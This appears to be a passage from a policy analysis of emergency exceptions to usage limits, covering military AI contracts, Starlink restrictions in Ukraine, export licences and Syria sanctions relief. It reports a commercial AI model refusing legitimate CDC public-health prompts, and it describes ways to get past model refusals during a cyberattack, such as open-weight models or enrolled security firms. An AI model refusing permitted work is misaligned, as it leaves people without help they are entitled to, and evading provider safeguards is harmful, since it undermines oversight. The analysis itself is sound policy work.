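"Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and drafters often use it for advice. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the view that AI should not serve these purposes without appropriate human oversight. That statement may reflect Google's intentions, but it gives Google no remedy.

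The contract also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. The Pentagon therefore does not need Google's consent, whatever a Google employee might say on the phone. This removes the ambiguity that caused trouble after the December meeting between Michael and Anthropic.

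The Pentagon may still need Google's engineers to adjust safety settings and filters, which Google must help with when the government asks. If a filter blocks a lawful use at three in the morning, t(decide) is almost zero because Google has no decision to make, but someone still has to reach an engineer, who then has to make the change. A guaranteed response time would help a commander more than the sentence about vetoes. Better still, the Pentagon could ask for the adjustments months earlier.

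Less is public about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported in February that, according to an administration official, one of three companies then negotiating had accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level. A second source identified the company as xAI, which did not respond to Axios. xAI now has an agreement for classified work. If its terms are as simple as the official suggested, no contractual limit could block a lawful use during an emergency, and xAI would have no contractual ground to object afterwards.

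| Provider | Autonomous weapons | Domestic surveillance | What the provider can do in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No independent direction where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No intentional surveillance of US persons; no use by the NSA without a new agreement | Block a request or lift a block through its own filters; terminate after a violation |
| Google | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight and control | The same wording | Adjust filters when the government asks; no veto |
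| xAI | No limit reported | No limit reported | No contractual power reported |

All three had already lifted their ordinary safeguards on the Pentagon's unclassified systems by February. One of Axios's sources thought this made little difference because people there mostly wanted help with slides. The dispute was about classified work, where officials told Axios that arguing over individual uses with a supplier was unworkable "before or after the fact". That objection rules out both live approval by the provider and later review. OpenAI says it can independently verify its limits, which is hard to reconcile with the objection unless the Pentagon is willing to be monitored and objects only to arguing over uses.

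### Procurement rules and defence bills

The January memorandum covers only the Pentagon. In March the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for agencies across the federal government, proposed a similar clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for all GSA contracts for AI capabilities. The draft would have required contractors to license their systems irrevocably for "any lawful" purpose, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of the provider's discretionary policies.

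The draft went further than Hegseth's memorandum because it directly addressed technical safeguards. But it did not require contractors to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* explains. A contractor would have had to remove a filter but could have left a trained refusal in place. An official who needs an answer quickly cannot tell which of the two blocked it, and the difference would not matter to them.

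Industry objected, and in June the GSA published a much narrower version. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government's licence would cover only the purposes defined in each contract and the model's commercially available features. Those features presumably come with the commercial safeguards. An agency that expects to need more in an emergency would have to write that need into the contract when it buys the model.

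Congress has focused on the Pentagon's conduct. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would require AI weapons to allow human supervision, intervention and manual control. The draft includes parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly that aimed to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Pentagon would have to meet these requirements, and providers would not have to approve anything.

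Several of the committee's provisions would make it easier to review an emergency afterward. Weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. A reviewer could then examine why a system fired, which is more than Anthropic could have learned under its own contract.

The committee also proposed a categorical ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, even during an incoming nuclear attack. Omitting an emergency exception makes sense because such a decision would arise during an attack or a false warning of one, so an exception for those circumstances would remove almost all of the ban.

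Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has asked Congress for a "five-second rule" on AI weapons, arguing that an operator with less time than that may simply approve whatever the machine proposes. The rule would be easy to follow in Michael's 90-second missile example but harder to follow against a swarm of drones. If one operator had to spend five seconds on each drone, 90 seconds would be enough for only 18, so the rule would need to let the operator approve a group of targets together.

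Proposals in the House of Representatives bear more directly on the dispute with Anthropic. One amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee would deny Pentagon funds for AI used in domestic surveillance that requires a warrant. In another committee, Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to stop agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk products. The committee voted it down, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. Liccardo's amendment would have protected a provider's right to insist on a limit, but it would not have made the limit easier to apply in an emergency.

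The House and Senate bills differ in how much oversight they would impose on autonomous systems (Field 2026, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, was still calling for stricter rules on 22 October, when it published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

### The CDC's refused prompts

The CDC's trouble with Claude in 2025 shows what can happen when nobody adjusts the safeguards beforehand. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March of that year, but the CDC had only the general commercial model.

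Anthropic acted promptly once it learned of the refusals, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government nevertheless repeatedly cited the incident in its briefs against the company. The judge saw no sign that the CDC was dissatisfied with the outcome.

The repair took some time, however. In the emails that Amodei and Michael exchanged from 4 December onward, Anthropic described the issue as "now almost resolved", so a problem from 2025 was not fully settled until December at the earliest. Such a delay is a nuisance for routine work, but it could be far more serious in the first week of an epidemic, even if the provider wanted to help and nobody doubted the customer's good faith.

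A model often cannot identify who is asking. A question about how a pathogen spreads looks the same whether it comes from an epidemiologist or someone planning an attack. Providers can block both, answer both, or verify in advance which users are epidemiologists.

### Vetted access for cybersecurity and biology

The same problem arises in cybersecurity, where a defender testing whether a flaw is dangerous may need to write the same kind of program to exploit it as a criminal would. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* set out a procedure for letting defenders do more.

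1. Automated monitors watch for requests that look like attacks. They may pass a suspicious request to an older and less capable model.
2. A user who does legitimate security work can verify their identity online, and a company can ask its OpenAI representative to enrol a whole team.
3. Researchers who need still more permissive models can apply to a separate programme, which admits people by invitation.
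4. Those whom OpenAI admits must still follow its usage policies. Stealing data, making or deploying malware, and testing systems destructively or without authorisation remain forbidden.

In April OpenAI introduced a model with fewer refusals for vetted defenders. The company warned that access might be more limited where it could not see how people used the model, such as when a customer had arranged for OpenAI to keep no data or reached the model through another company's platform. OpenAI was in effect asking for visibility in return for permission, which is reasonable for a bank's security team but may be impossible for an intelligence agency or a hospital with confidential records.

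Anthropic has two comparable arrangements. In April 2026 it announced the Cyber Verification Program, which invites applications from security professionals who do work such as vulnerability research or penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. Project Glasswing, from the same month, was much more selective. Anthropic judged a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too capable at finding software flaws for general release, and gave it to a group of large companies and foundations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

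A water utility could not simply sign up for Glasswing. It was supposed to benefit indirectly, because the makers of its software would use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers found them. This is probably a better use of the model than responding to emergencies, because it can prevent them.

Biology programmes involve more scrutiny. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes special access for institutions doing beneficial life-science work. OpenAI considers each applicant's purpose, biosafety practices and security. Approved institutions can get detailed answers to questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses, but help with making a weapon stays blocked. A review of laboratory practices is unlikely to be finished in an afternoon, so an institution like the CDC needs to complete it before an outbreak.

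### Enrolling during an attack

Suppose a hospital discovers at two in the morning that ransomware is spreading through its network. Its technicians ask a model to take apart the malware to learn how it spreads, but the model refuses because the request looks like an attempt to build malware. If the hospital has enrolled, a standing exception lets its technicians continue, and the provider's monitors can check their requests later.

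If the hospital has not enrolled, a technician could try the online identity check, which might take minutes. To get access for the whole team, the hospital would have to reach its representative at OpenAI, who is probably asleep. It could not get into an invitation-only programme before morning. OpenAI and Anthropic did not promise a decision within a fixed time when they announced these programmes, so a defender cannot plan on having an answer by a given hour.

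The hospital still has options. The older model to which OpenAI diverts suspicious requests may be good enough, and much of the work of containing an attack, such as reading logs and isolating machines, need not trigger a safeguard. The hospital could also call a security firm that has already enrolled. Many organisations keep such a firm on retainer, and the firm could use its access to help clients that never applied. The technicians could also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without the provider's permission.

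A provider could speed up late enrolment by granting temporary access to anyone who passes an identity check and declares an emergency, then recording everything they do and reviewing the account the next day. But an attacker with a stolen identity could also declare an emergency, and the review would not recover any data stolen in the meantime. Temporary access is therefore easier to justify for analysing malware than for writing it.

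### Microsoft's review of an Israeli military unit

A provider can also wait for evidence of misuse before intervening. Microsoft did this with Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August the company announced a formal review by outside lawyers.

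The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, and did not look at the recordings. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the company had not accessed the Israeli defence ministry's content because it respects its customers' privacy. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

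Microsoft then disabled certain ministry subscriptions, including their cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and other countries in the region. Disabling specific services instead of terminating the whole contract reduced the risk that a penalty for past surveillance would leave hospitals or power stations exposed to a cyberattack.

The review also came late, as such reviews usually do. Fifty days passed between the Guardian's report and Smith's message, and the surveillance had begun long before the report. According to the Guardian, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication. Microsoft could stop supplying the service, but it could not undo the surveillance or control what happened to the data next. Without the journalists, Microsoft might not have investigated at all, since its business records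 showed how much storage the ministry was buying but not who had been recorded.

Microsoft had already tried live approval with the same government. In May 2025 it disclosed that, in the weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it had given Israel limited emergency support beyond the terms of its commercial agreements to help rescue hostages. It approved some requests and refused others, and said it had tried to protect the privacy and other rights of civilians in Gaza. This was feasible because the emergency lasted for weeks and Israel was asking for extra help, so a refusal left it with the services it already had. But a commander who asks Anthropic to lift a limit may have no other way to act.

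## Starlink and long-range missiles in Ukraine: suppliers deciding during a war

Ukraine has fought Russia since 2022 with equipment that foreign suppliers can restrict. Its troops communicate and steer drones through Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and some of its missiles depend on American data to find their targets. Ukraine has had to seek approval for both during the war, and these suppliers, unlike Anthropic, could enforce a refusal.

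Starlink's early use in Ukraine shows how quickly a supplier can approve a request during a war. Two days after Russia invaded, Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, publicly asked Elon Musk for terminals. Musk replied ten hours later that the service was active, according to Reuters (2025). SpaceX had already discussed service in Ukraine with the US government, which probably helped it respond quickly.

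### The request for coverage near Crimea

In September 2022 Ukraine planned to attack Russian warships at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive sea drones that relied on Starlink. The service did not reach Sevastopol, so Ukrainian officials asked Musk to extend it. Fedorov texted him that the drones "can destroy any cruiser or submarine" (Mediaite, *Walter Isaacson Corrects Reporting on Elon Musk Cutting Ukrainian Military's Access*). Musk refused, and said a year later that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation" (Fortune, 2023).

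Walter Isaacson acknowledged on 8 September 2023 that Starlink had never been enabled in Crimea, according to Snopes (2023). His biography of Musk, published that year, had said that Musk ordered engineers to disable existing coverage there, which Musk denied. On 9 September, Isaacson said he had also been wrong to think that Musk first decided on the night of the attack not to let Ukraine use Starlink for it.

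In Isaacson's first version, SpaceX took away a working service during an operation. In the corrected version, SpaceX already had a limit, Ukraine asked for an exception, and Musk refused. The exception required live approval, and Fedorov could text Musk directly, so difficulty reaching him was not why the request failed.

Isaacson also wrote that the Ukrainians believed they had coverage all the way to Crimea. A customer who learns of a limit during an attack is hardly better off than if the supplier had made it up that night. If SpaceX had told Ukraine where coverage ended, Ukraine could have argued for an exception weeks earlier or planned the attack without Starlink.

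### The reported shutdown around Kherson

Later that month, SpaceX may have done what Isaacson wrongly described. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, a southern region that Ukraine was trying to retake. One dated the order to 30 September, and the other two to around then. SpaceX staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

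Ukrainian soldiers lost contact with one another, surveillance drones stopped transmitting, and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

A SpaceX spokesperson called the report "inaccurate" without naming an error. A few months earlier, Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing." The evidence for an outage is stronger than the evidence for its cause, since people in the region described losing service but could not know why. One of them remembered an interruption of several hours and another of several days. The claim that there was an order comes from the three anonymous sources, who believed that Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation.

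If they are right, Ukraine never had a chance to ask for an exception. Its officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations, while soldiers could not tell whether the cause was a technical fault, sabotage or a decision by the provider. An unannounced shutdown is worse for the customer than a refusal, because the service fails after the customer has committed troops to a plan.

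### The Pentagon becomes the customer

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps to prevent it. That summer the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine. The parties did not disclose its terms, but Quilty Space, a research firm, put the agreement at $537 million.

The contract gave the US government a claim to decide how Ukraine uses the service, and Ukraine has acted on that basis. President Volodymyr Zelensky has said that Ukraine's defence ministry sought American approval, and more than $1 billion, to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

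But SpaceX still runs the network. Ukraine's forces now rely heavily on Starshield, a military-grade service that the US government buys from SpaceX and that uses the commercial Starlink satellites. In a letter to Musk, Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wrote that sharing those satellites does not authorise SpaceX to make "unilateral changes to the service". That may well be correct as a reading of the contract. But although the government bought a right to decide, it does not have sole control of the network, so an engineer at SpaceX could still make a change.

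### Registering terminals in advance

Russia also used Starlink. On 26 January 2026, a Russian drone guided through Starlink circled over Kyiv for several hours, according to *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026). Ukraine asked SpaceX for help, and the two agreed on measures within days.

One was a speed limit, for which The Record cites a preliminary figure of about 75 km/h, slower than Russian strike drones typically fly. The other was a whitelist, in force from 2 February. Ukraine decides which terminals belong on it, and SpaceX blocks the rest. According to *Countering russian drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, civilians register at government service centres with an identity document, while the armed forces have a separate channel.

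SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals on 5 February, ten days after the flight over Kyiv. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, reports that Russian units' communications deteriorated, while an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister saw no serious problems on his own side. Technical control is most useful in this form, where the customer sets the conditions, the supplier enforces them, and a soldier with a registered terminal doesn't need to ask anyone for approval.

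However, the whitelist depends on reliable registration. Khimich writes that Ukraine later found a Russian agent had registered more than 1,000 terminals. AI providers that vet cybersecurity customers in advance also risk approving people who work for an adversary.

### The speed cap of October 2026

Overnight on 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones that relied on Starshield began losing their connection at high speed. NV's *SpaceX restricts Starlink use on Ukrainian military drones, disrupting missions* (2026) reported a new limit of 100 miles (160 km) per hour. Ukrainian officials had received no warning.

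The cap disrupted strikes on Russian forces, but it also slowed the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against incoming attack drones. A speed limit applies equally to defensive and offensive drones, so stopping strikes while permitting air defence would have required exempting particular terminals beforehand.

Who ordered the cap is still in dispute. Three officials said the order came from inside the White House, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). A senior US official replied that the president had made no such request, which leaves open whether somebody else did. Musk said that the US military or the president decides any limits on Starshield. Administration sources told Axios that the administration had nothing to do with the matter, according to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink's operations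 in Ukraine came from White House* (2026). On 20 October, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* attributed the restriction to Musk, citing people familiar with the matter.

Ukraine spent 14 and 15 October calling the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. A senior Ukrainian official said Kyiv was told that the decision was the White House's. The cap remained until 24 October, according to officials cited in ABC News' *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026). Zelensky thanked members of Congress, the media and the president, among others, for getting it lifted. Ukraine's need for that much help shows that it had no working procedure for emergency approval.

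On the day the cap ended, Musk accused Ukraine of breaking the civilian service's terms by using it for offensive drone strikes, and said SpaceX had closed "that loophole" the week before. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, answered that using the civilian service for medium- and long-range strikes was physically impossible, because civilian terminals on drones already stopped working above 70 to 90 km/h and did not work in Russia at all. His answer does not rule out slower attacks near the front.

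Musk described the civilian service as limited to "civilian or defensive use". The published terms, quoted in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026), are stricter: Starlink is not designed or intended for "offensive or defensive weaponry". An interceptor drone therefore fits Musk's description but is doubtful under the terms. Ukraine would be unwise to rely on his description, since he can change his mind without amending the terms.

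Review afterward has produced little. Anadolu's *US senators seek Pentagon watchdog probe into reported Starshield disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) reports that nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether US officials had approved the disruption or known of it in advance. The inspector general declined within two weeks. ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026) reports that he had first suggested the senators ask the under secretary for policy, whose office said the matter was contractual and one for the Air Force and the Space Force. Those two services manage the SpaceX contract, so they would be examining their own arrangement.

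By 20 November Zelensky was saying that Starshield faced limits again, according to Cohen, Hansler and Atwood (2026), in *Trump intel chief warned no funding for Musk's SpaceX without answers*. Himes, who is due to chair the committee from January, warned that it could not authorise money for "government systems that the government will not fully control". Congress has not yet restricted any funding, and Mollman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute*, says it is unclear whether Himes has the votes.

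### American approval for long-range strikes

Governments that supply Ukraine with long-range missiles decide how it may use them. In November 2024 President Biden let Ukraine fire ATACMS, American ballistic missiles with a range of about 300 km, at targets inside Russia. Fortune (2024) reports that the arrival of North Korean troops prompted the change.

The Pentagon under President Trump then introduced an approval procedure without announcing it, and The Wall Street Journal revealed it on 23 August 2025. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, designed the procedure. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon has quietly barred Ukrainian long-range strikes in Russia with US missiles*, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had the final say over each strike, and Ukraine had fired no ATACMS into Russia since late spring.

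Officials told the Journal that the Pentagon had refused at least one request, according to Ynetnews' *US barred Ukraine from firing long-range missiles on Russian soil, report says*. The number of refusals may understate the effect of the months-long block, since it leaves out any strikes that Ukraine didn't propose because it expected a refusal. For a moving target, such as a mobile launcher or a train, a slow approval would have the same effect as a refusal.

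The procedure also covered missiles from European countries because Ukraine used American targeting data to fire them, according to Ukrainian News. Even if Britain gave Ukraine a Storm Shadow missile and approved its use, Washington could still prevent the strike. A supplier of one essential input can therefore veto the use of equipment it did not make. Switzerland, by contrast, must rely on a buyer's promise to seek its consent before re-exporting Swiss arms.

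The US has since used data as leverage in other ways. Reuters reported that during the October 2026 quarrel, American officials privately threatened to stop warning Ukraine of Russian missile launches. However, Trump said on 14 October that the US was still sharing intelligence.

### What a switch adds to a limit

These cases differ from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in what happens when the supplier says no, or says nothing.

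| Case | What the supplier controlled | If the supplier did not answer a request |
|---|---|---|
| Starlink near Crimea, 2022 | Coverage, which was off | The drones had no connection |
| Starshield, October 2026 | The speed at which terminals worked | The cap stayed |
| Long-range missiles, 2025 | Approval, targeting data and future deliveries | Ukraine could not strike with American support |
| Claude on military systems | The customer's promise | Claude kept working |

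The limit on Ukraine's use of ATACMS missiles was stronger than a promise but weaker than a technical block. Ukraine presumably could have broken it with a missile it already held, but it would have risked losing the data and deliveries it needed for the next one. The more often a customer needs something new from the supplier, the more a contractual limit works like a technical one. An AI provider that hosts its model, as OpenAI does for the Pentagon, resembles SpaceX in this respect, because every request passes through the provider's computers.

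### Whether suppliers should have this power

The risk of escalation is the best argument for live approval by the provider. On 21 September 2022 President Putin threatened to use nuclear weapons if Russia's territorial integrity was at risk, and some senior US officials took him seriously. Musk was talking to officials in Washington at the time and shared their concern. A contract drafted that spring could hardly have anticipated the threat, so it is reasonable to want someone who can intervene when the danger changes.

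The supplier also risks retaliation. Russia warned the United Nations that month that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation", and SpaceX's satellites serve civilians in many countries, so Musk had a practical reason to worry about complicity. A company that does not want its network to guide an attack has a good case for refusing beforehand, when the customer can still find another supplier.

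Neither argument shows that Musk should have made the decision. He knew more than anyone about his satellites, but whether Russia would use nuclear weapons is a question for governments, which have the relevant intelligence and answer to voters. Senator Jack Reed made this objection after the Crimea story came out: "Neither Elon Musk, nor any private citizen, can have the last word" on US national security (Fortune (2023)). Anthropic's argument about Claude's reliability is stronger in this respect because it concerns the company's own product.

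Moving the decision to Washington addresses Reed's concern but does not help a Ukrainian commander much. The American government has its own aims, which may not match the needs of the battle. It was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries when the October cap appeared, and it was trying to draw the Kremlin into peace talks during the missile review. Ukrainians also had no vote in the elections that make Washington accountable.

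Customers who notice such a switch try not to depend on it. Poland's foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, told Reuters that in wartime "you want duplicated systems", and Taiwan is developing its own satellite network. Ukraine has also looked for alternatives, but a senior official there said they take time and money, whereas Starlink already works.

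## Export licences and sanctions: general permission and case-by-case approval

Governments prohibit many more exports and payments than they want to stop. The United States restricts exports of certain computers, chemicals and aircraft parts because a few buyers would use them for weapons. A licensing system permits some transactions under published rules and requires an official to decide on the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic do something comparable when they vet security researchers.

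A general licence permits a class of transactions for anyone who meets its conditions, without an application. US export rules call this a licence exception. It is a form of permission in advance. A specific licence permits one applicant to carry out the transaction described in an application. An exporter can also get a specific licence in advance, but one who applies during an emergency has to wait for live approval.

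### Permission without an application

*Part 740*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out the licence exceptions for goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter that uses an exception certifies that it meets the conditions, enters the exception's three-letter code on any export declaration the rules require, and keeps records. BIS does not approve the shipment, but an investigator can later compare the exporter's claim with the records.

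One exception covers shipments below a certain value. An exporter might understate the price on the invoice to qualify, so the rule uses the selling price or the market price, whichever is higher. Anyone drafting an exception that applies without approval has to anticipate such tricks.

Another exception, called GOV, depends mainly on who the goods are for. The eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* lets companies ship goods to a US agency for its official use. The American Red Cross does not count as an agency, so the same shipment to it may need a licence, however urgent the need. Companies can also export at the written request of the Defense Department. Defence officials can therefore invoke the exception without a decision from BIS, and their letter is a record of who took responsibility. An AI provider could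 let certain officers invoke an exception in the same way, but for a missile 90 seconds away they would have to write the letter in advance.

BIS can suspend or revoke any licence exception without notice, and can order goods already at sea to return. It may have good reasons, such as discovering that a buyer works for a hostile army. But an unannounced change can disrupt an operation, as the Starshield speed cap of October 2026 disrupted Ukraine's drone strikes. An AI contract should therefore specify how much notice the provider must give before withdrawing an exception.

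Stricter rules cover weapons, and they once contained an exemption for urgent cases. LegalFix's *Section 126.4* still has the old wording. A company could send equipment to a US agency abroad without a licence if the need was too urgent to obtain one in time. The agency had to request the shipment in a contract or in writing, and no foreign person could receive the equipment. Clifford Chance's *State Department expands ITAR 126.4 exemption for US Government contractors* (2019) says restricting the exemption to extreme urgency and American recipients considerably reduced its use.

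The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019) replaced this exemption with a broader one that does not require urgency. A company can now ship without a licence to a US agency at the agency's request, or to someone else at the agency's written direction, if the shipment is for an activity the rules allow that agency to carry out. The Defense Technology Security Administration's *DoD Exemption Guidelines Summary* justifies the change by saying that the government has already vetted these transfers. The current text, the eCFR's *Transfers by or for the United States Government*, generally requires approval for a later change of user or purpose.

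The new exemption is easier to apply under pressure because it mostly requires a company to check whether it has a written direction. The old one required the company to estimate how long a licence would have taken. A usage limit with an exception for cases "where there is no time to ask" would require an AI customer to make a similar estimate about the provider's approval.

### Waiting for a specific licence

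An exporter that fits no exception must apply. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, officials have 90 days to decide or to send the case to the president. If the agencies keep disagreeing, the steps use up the whole period:

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS decides, or refers the application to other agencies | 9 | 9 |
| The agencies make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
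| The chair of a joint committee settles disagreements | 14 | 53 |
| A dissenting agency appeals | 5 | 58 |
| A more senior committee votes | 11 | 69 |
| A dissenting agency appeals again | 5 | 74 |
| A board chaired by the commerce secretary votes | 11 | 85 |
| A dissenting agency appeals to the president | 5 | 90 |

The wait can be longer, because the time BIS spends checking a foreign buyer or waiting for answers from the applicant isn't counted. If another agency gives no reasoned recommendation within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection, so the agency cannot block a licence by failing to respond. The applicant still needs approval from BIS.

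Most licences last four years and cover only the items, purposes and parties in the application. The exporter must keep records even of licences it never used.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748*, exporters can request faster processing in an emergency by telephone or fax. They must quote their application number, so they must have already filed an application. BIS will speed up its own evaluation, and try to speed up those of other agencies, if it considers this justified "in its sole judgement". The rule sets no deadline for an answer. An emergency licence expires by the end of the calendar month after the one in which BIS issues it, so it lasts between four weeks and two months. This short validity period is a sensible way to limit the harm from a hurried decision, and an AI provider could set a similarly early expiry for any approval it gives at night.

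Under the regulations, an exporter cannot apply for a licence once the goods are aboard the ship or plane. A company that exported without a required licence must write to the enforcement office to explain why. This letter resembles the justification a user gives after a break-glass override, except that the company has broken the law.

The approving office may also be short of staff. During a lapse in federal funding, BIS gave priority to applications urgently needed for national security or the safety of life and property, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export license processing focusing on national security, safety*. Exporters had to add a brief justification and send an email. Putting emergencies first is reasonable, but it doesn't help exporters who must act before someone can read the email.

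### The earthquake in Syria

On 6 February 2023 two large earthquakes struck southern Turkey and northern Syria. US sanctions prohibited most dealings with Syria, but the Treasury Department's *Treasury Issues Syria General License 23 To Aid In Earthquake Disaster Relief* (2023) explains that earlier general licences already permitted most humanitarian work by the United Nations, the US government and non-governmental organisations, including in areas the Syrian government held. Many large charities therefore already had permission when the earthquakes struck.

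Three days later, on 9 February, the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, issued a new general licence. For 180 days, it authorised "all transactions related to earthquake relief efforts in Syria" that the Syrian sanctions would otherwise prohibit (*Publication of Syria Web General License 23*, 2023). The older licences depended partly on who was helping, while this one depended mainly on the purpose of the transaction. Charities could use it, but so could a construction company or a family abroad sending money for tents.

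The new licence still did not allow imports of Syrian oil into the United States, or dealings with people whose property the sanctions had blocked, except the Syrian government. If the only firm with an excavator belonged to a blocked businessman, hiring that firm would need separate permission. OFAC gave a telephone number and an email address for such requests and promised to prioritise them, but it did not promise to answer by a deadline.

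Steptoe's *Additional OFAC Guidance And BIS Licensing Policy Statement On Earthquake Relief* (2023) reports that OFAC published guidance on 21 February on what the licence covered. The examples in WorldECR's *OFAC issues earthquake sanctions compliance guidance* (2023) include food, medicine, temporary shelters, search and rescue, and removing rubble from collapsed buildings. The guidance came 15 days after the earthquakes, when almost nobody could still have been alive under the rubble, so it was too late for a donor who had waited for confirmation before paying for a rescue team. OFAC could have published the same list years earlier, since earthquakes cause much the same needs everywhere.

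The licence also did not override other agencies' licensing requirements, as Baker McKenzie's *OFAC issues general license authorizing earthquake relief efforts in Syria* points out. Most of BIS's licence exceptions were unavailable for Syria, so a charity with permission to pay for American equipment might still have needed a licence to ship it. BIS issued its own statement about earthquake relief.

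OFAC's six-month licence expired on 8 August, but rebuilding takes much longer. A fixed end date makes it easier to grant a broad exception quickly, but officials then have to remember to renew it if the need continues.

### Over-compliance

The older licences may already have permitted most aid, but the Treasury would still have needed another if donors and banks were unsure what the older ones allowed. Wally Adeyemo, the deputy secretary, said the blanket licence would let people focus on "saving lives and rebuilding". Over-compliance means refusing a legal transaction for fear that it is illegal or that checking would cost too much.

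A bank can have good commercial reasons to refuse a transfer that is almost certainly lawful. Suppose it would earn $30 from a charity's transfer to Syria and sees one chance in 10,000 of a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is $100, so the bank would lose money on average by accepting. US sanctions law can penalise honest mistakes, which gives the bank more reason to refuse. If it does, it gives up $30, but the charity may lose the chance to rescue someone. No regulator will penalise the bank for refusing, because it has broken no rule.

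General License 23 was meant to change this calculation. It let American banks assume that whoever started a transfer had complied with the licence, unless the banks knew or had reason to know otherwise. A bank therefore did not have to investigate whether a charity's trucks were carrying tents. In the example, if this rule reduced the chance of a penalty to one in 100,000, the expected penalty would fall to $10 and the transfer would be worth making.

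It is unclear whether banks became more willing. The licence did not require anyone to register or report its use, so it produced no count of the transfers people made under it or of those that banks refused. On the day of issue, the Treasury predicted that banks "should have what they need", but the guidance twelve days later suggests that some people still had doubts. Requiring reports would have produced better evidence, but the extra work might have discouraged some of the people the licence was meant to help.

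An AI usage limit could use the same reliance rule. If an exception applies only during a declared attack, an analyst should be able to rely on the commander's word that there is one. Otherwise the analyst may refuse to use the model, just as a bank worried about breaching sanctions may refuse a transfer.

### Arms sales that skip congressional review

The US president must normally notify Congress 30 days before concluding a large government-to-government arms sale, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). The rule covers major equipment worth at least $14 million and other defence articles or services worth at least $50 million. For close allies such as Israel and NATO members, the period is 15 days and the thresholds are higher. The sale does not need Congress's consent, but Congress can try to block it by passing a law. Before the formal notice, members can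 also place an informal hold, which the State Department usually respects.

The president can waive the waiting period by certifying that an emergency requires an immediate sale. The president must give a detailed justification, but the law does not define an emergency.

In May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, acting for the president, used this power for 22 transfers worth about $8.1 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He cited threats from Iran. Members of Congress had placed holds on 15 of the transfers, six of them for more than a year, mainly because airstrikes by the Saudi-led coalition were killing civilians in Yemen. Congress passed three bills to stop the sales, but President Trump vetoed them.

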